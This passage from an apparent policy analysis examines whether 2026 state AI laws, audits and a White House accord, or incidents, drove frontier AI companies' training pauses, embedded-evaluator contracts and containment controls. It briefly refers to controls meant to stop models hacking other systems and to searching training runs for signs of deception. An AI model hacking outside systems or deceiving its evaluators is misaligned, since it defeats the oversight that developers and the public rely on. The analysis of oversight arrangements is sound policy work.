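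Embedded evaluators could find problems that the laws' model reports miss. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Neither the transparency report nor the Model Report is due that early.

The arrangements also have weaknesses that none of the three laws corrects. Anthropic will pay Accenture, its first named evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group. Evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess (cited in Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

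Employees may also hesitate to speak freely. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to a CNBC report reproduced in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. SB 53's whistleblower rule does not mention outside evaluators, so it probably does not protect an employee who raises a concern with one.

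### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight:

1. internal controls on models during training and deployment, including controls to stop them from hacking other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
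3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent board committee that receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it does not appoint a government auditor or set a common testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". The signatories committed to the controls "regardless of whether this is required" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). They also accepted that it might make sense to put the steps into law later.

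On paper, the accord asks for more outside checking than SB 53 does, but no authority can penalise a company for ignoring it.

Amodei and Altman made the first pledges to embed evaluators 17 days before the accord, so it cannot explain them. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also predates the accord, by 11 days. The accord may have helped turn the pledges into contracts. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced METR's access, mentioned both the company's September commitment and the accord. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI linked its November agreements to the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord's effect would be easier to judge at Google, Meta and xAI. If they appoint evaluators in 2027, the accord will be a plausible cause.

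The audits that Illinois will require from January 2027 complicate that test, because a company that expects to need an auditor anyway has less reason to resist one now. Still, checking whether a company follows its framework is different from searching a training run for signs of deception, and an Illinois auditor would not need to work inside the company for months.

### The case for incidents and capabilities

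The timing, stated reasons and subject matter of these changes all suggest that incidents and more capable models drove most of them. SB 53 covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but the summer's changes dealt mainly with hacking and containment, where the companies had just had incidents. A general effort to comply with the Act would probably have produced changes spread more evenly across these risks.

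Differences between companies also suggest that a legal minimum did not cause the pauses. Such a minimum should have required xAI to pause too, since it has the same duties under SB 53 as OpenAI and Anthropic, but xAI does not appear to have announced a comparable pause. The Next Web reports that a Google DeepMind employee who thought only the leading companies were in a position to ease off asked, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?"

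On 4 September the legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois acts asked the leading developers to negotiate a joint pact on the pace of development, with independent verification. The legislators expected the technology to move faster than governments could, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), but said the pact should not replace government action.

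### The case that the laws helped

Companies respond to incidents with the rules and staff they already have. OpenAI slowed work on Astra because it had a written definition of Critical capability and had said what it would do if a model reached it. This practice predates SB 53, which requires every large frontier developer to publish thresholds and describe the mitigations for models that reach them.

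Published goals can also help managers move staff and money. Anthropic writes in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that many of its safety goals need large efforts across the company. The roadmap is part of its voluntary policy, though, so it is better evidence for the general argument about public commitments than for an effect of SB 53.

The laws may also have led companies to hire people who then made it easier to pause training during the July crisis. A developer needs staff who know what its models are doing to meet SB 53's filing and reporting duties. This explanation is plausible, but companies publish little about their compliance teams, and no executive or employee appears to have publicly credited one of the three laws with any of the changes in the table. No developer appears to have blamed the AI Act's general-purpose rules for delaying one of these models in Europe, either.

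OpenAI's silence about the law is weaker evidence than it seems. If the company had written in August that the law required it to pause training, readers would have asked whether its earlier training had broken the law, and by early September California had a formal investigation under way. A company's lawyers would prefer to call the pause a voluntary act of caution.

By the autumn, legal exposure in general probably mattered. The Commission had sent its first binding requests for information, and the US Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into the industry. OpenAI signed its agreements with evaluators on the day California sued it, and published its fuller account of risk management two days later. The lawsuit cannot have prompted the agreements, because OpenAI had said in October that it was already finalising the contracts, but the investigation may have encouraged them. Little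 of that exposure came from SB 53, since California based its suit on older laws.

Companies may also have been trying to influence future laws. In August, federal legislators were promoting an AI Kill Switch Act. *OpenAI tightens controls*, from Rep. Lieu's office, describes the bill alongside OpenAI's new security measures. A developer that shows restraint may hope for a milder law, or one that resembles its existing practices.

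### Changes without a clear cause

The incidents are a sufficient explanation for OpenAI's training pauses and for Anthropic's summer halt to outside evaluations. The causes of four other changes are harder to establish:

- **The release limits on Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra.** OpenAI's voluntary thresholds, its enforceable promise on deployment and possible pressure from the White House all favoured the same decision.
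- **Anthropic's spring security campaign.** Mythos is the likeliest cause, but the approach of European enforcement may have affected the timing or the choice of measures.
- **The terms for embedded evaluators.** The chief executives' pledges explain why the companies began. The accord, the coming Illinois audits and the state investigation could each have influenced what they agreed to.
- **Meta's delay.** Meta has published too little to connect it with an incident, a test result or a legal duty.

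California's lawsuit may produce better evidence about OpenAI. If the case gets far enough for the state to demand internal documents, they could show whether the staff who ordered the July pause consulted the company's SB 53 framework or its lawyers beforehand.
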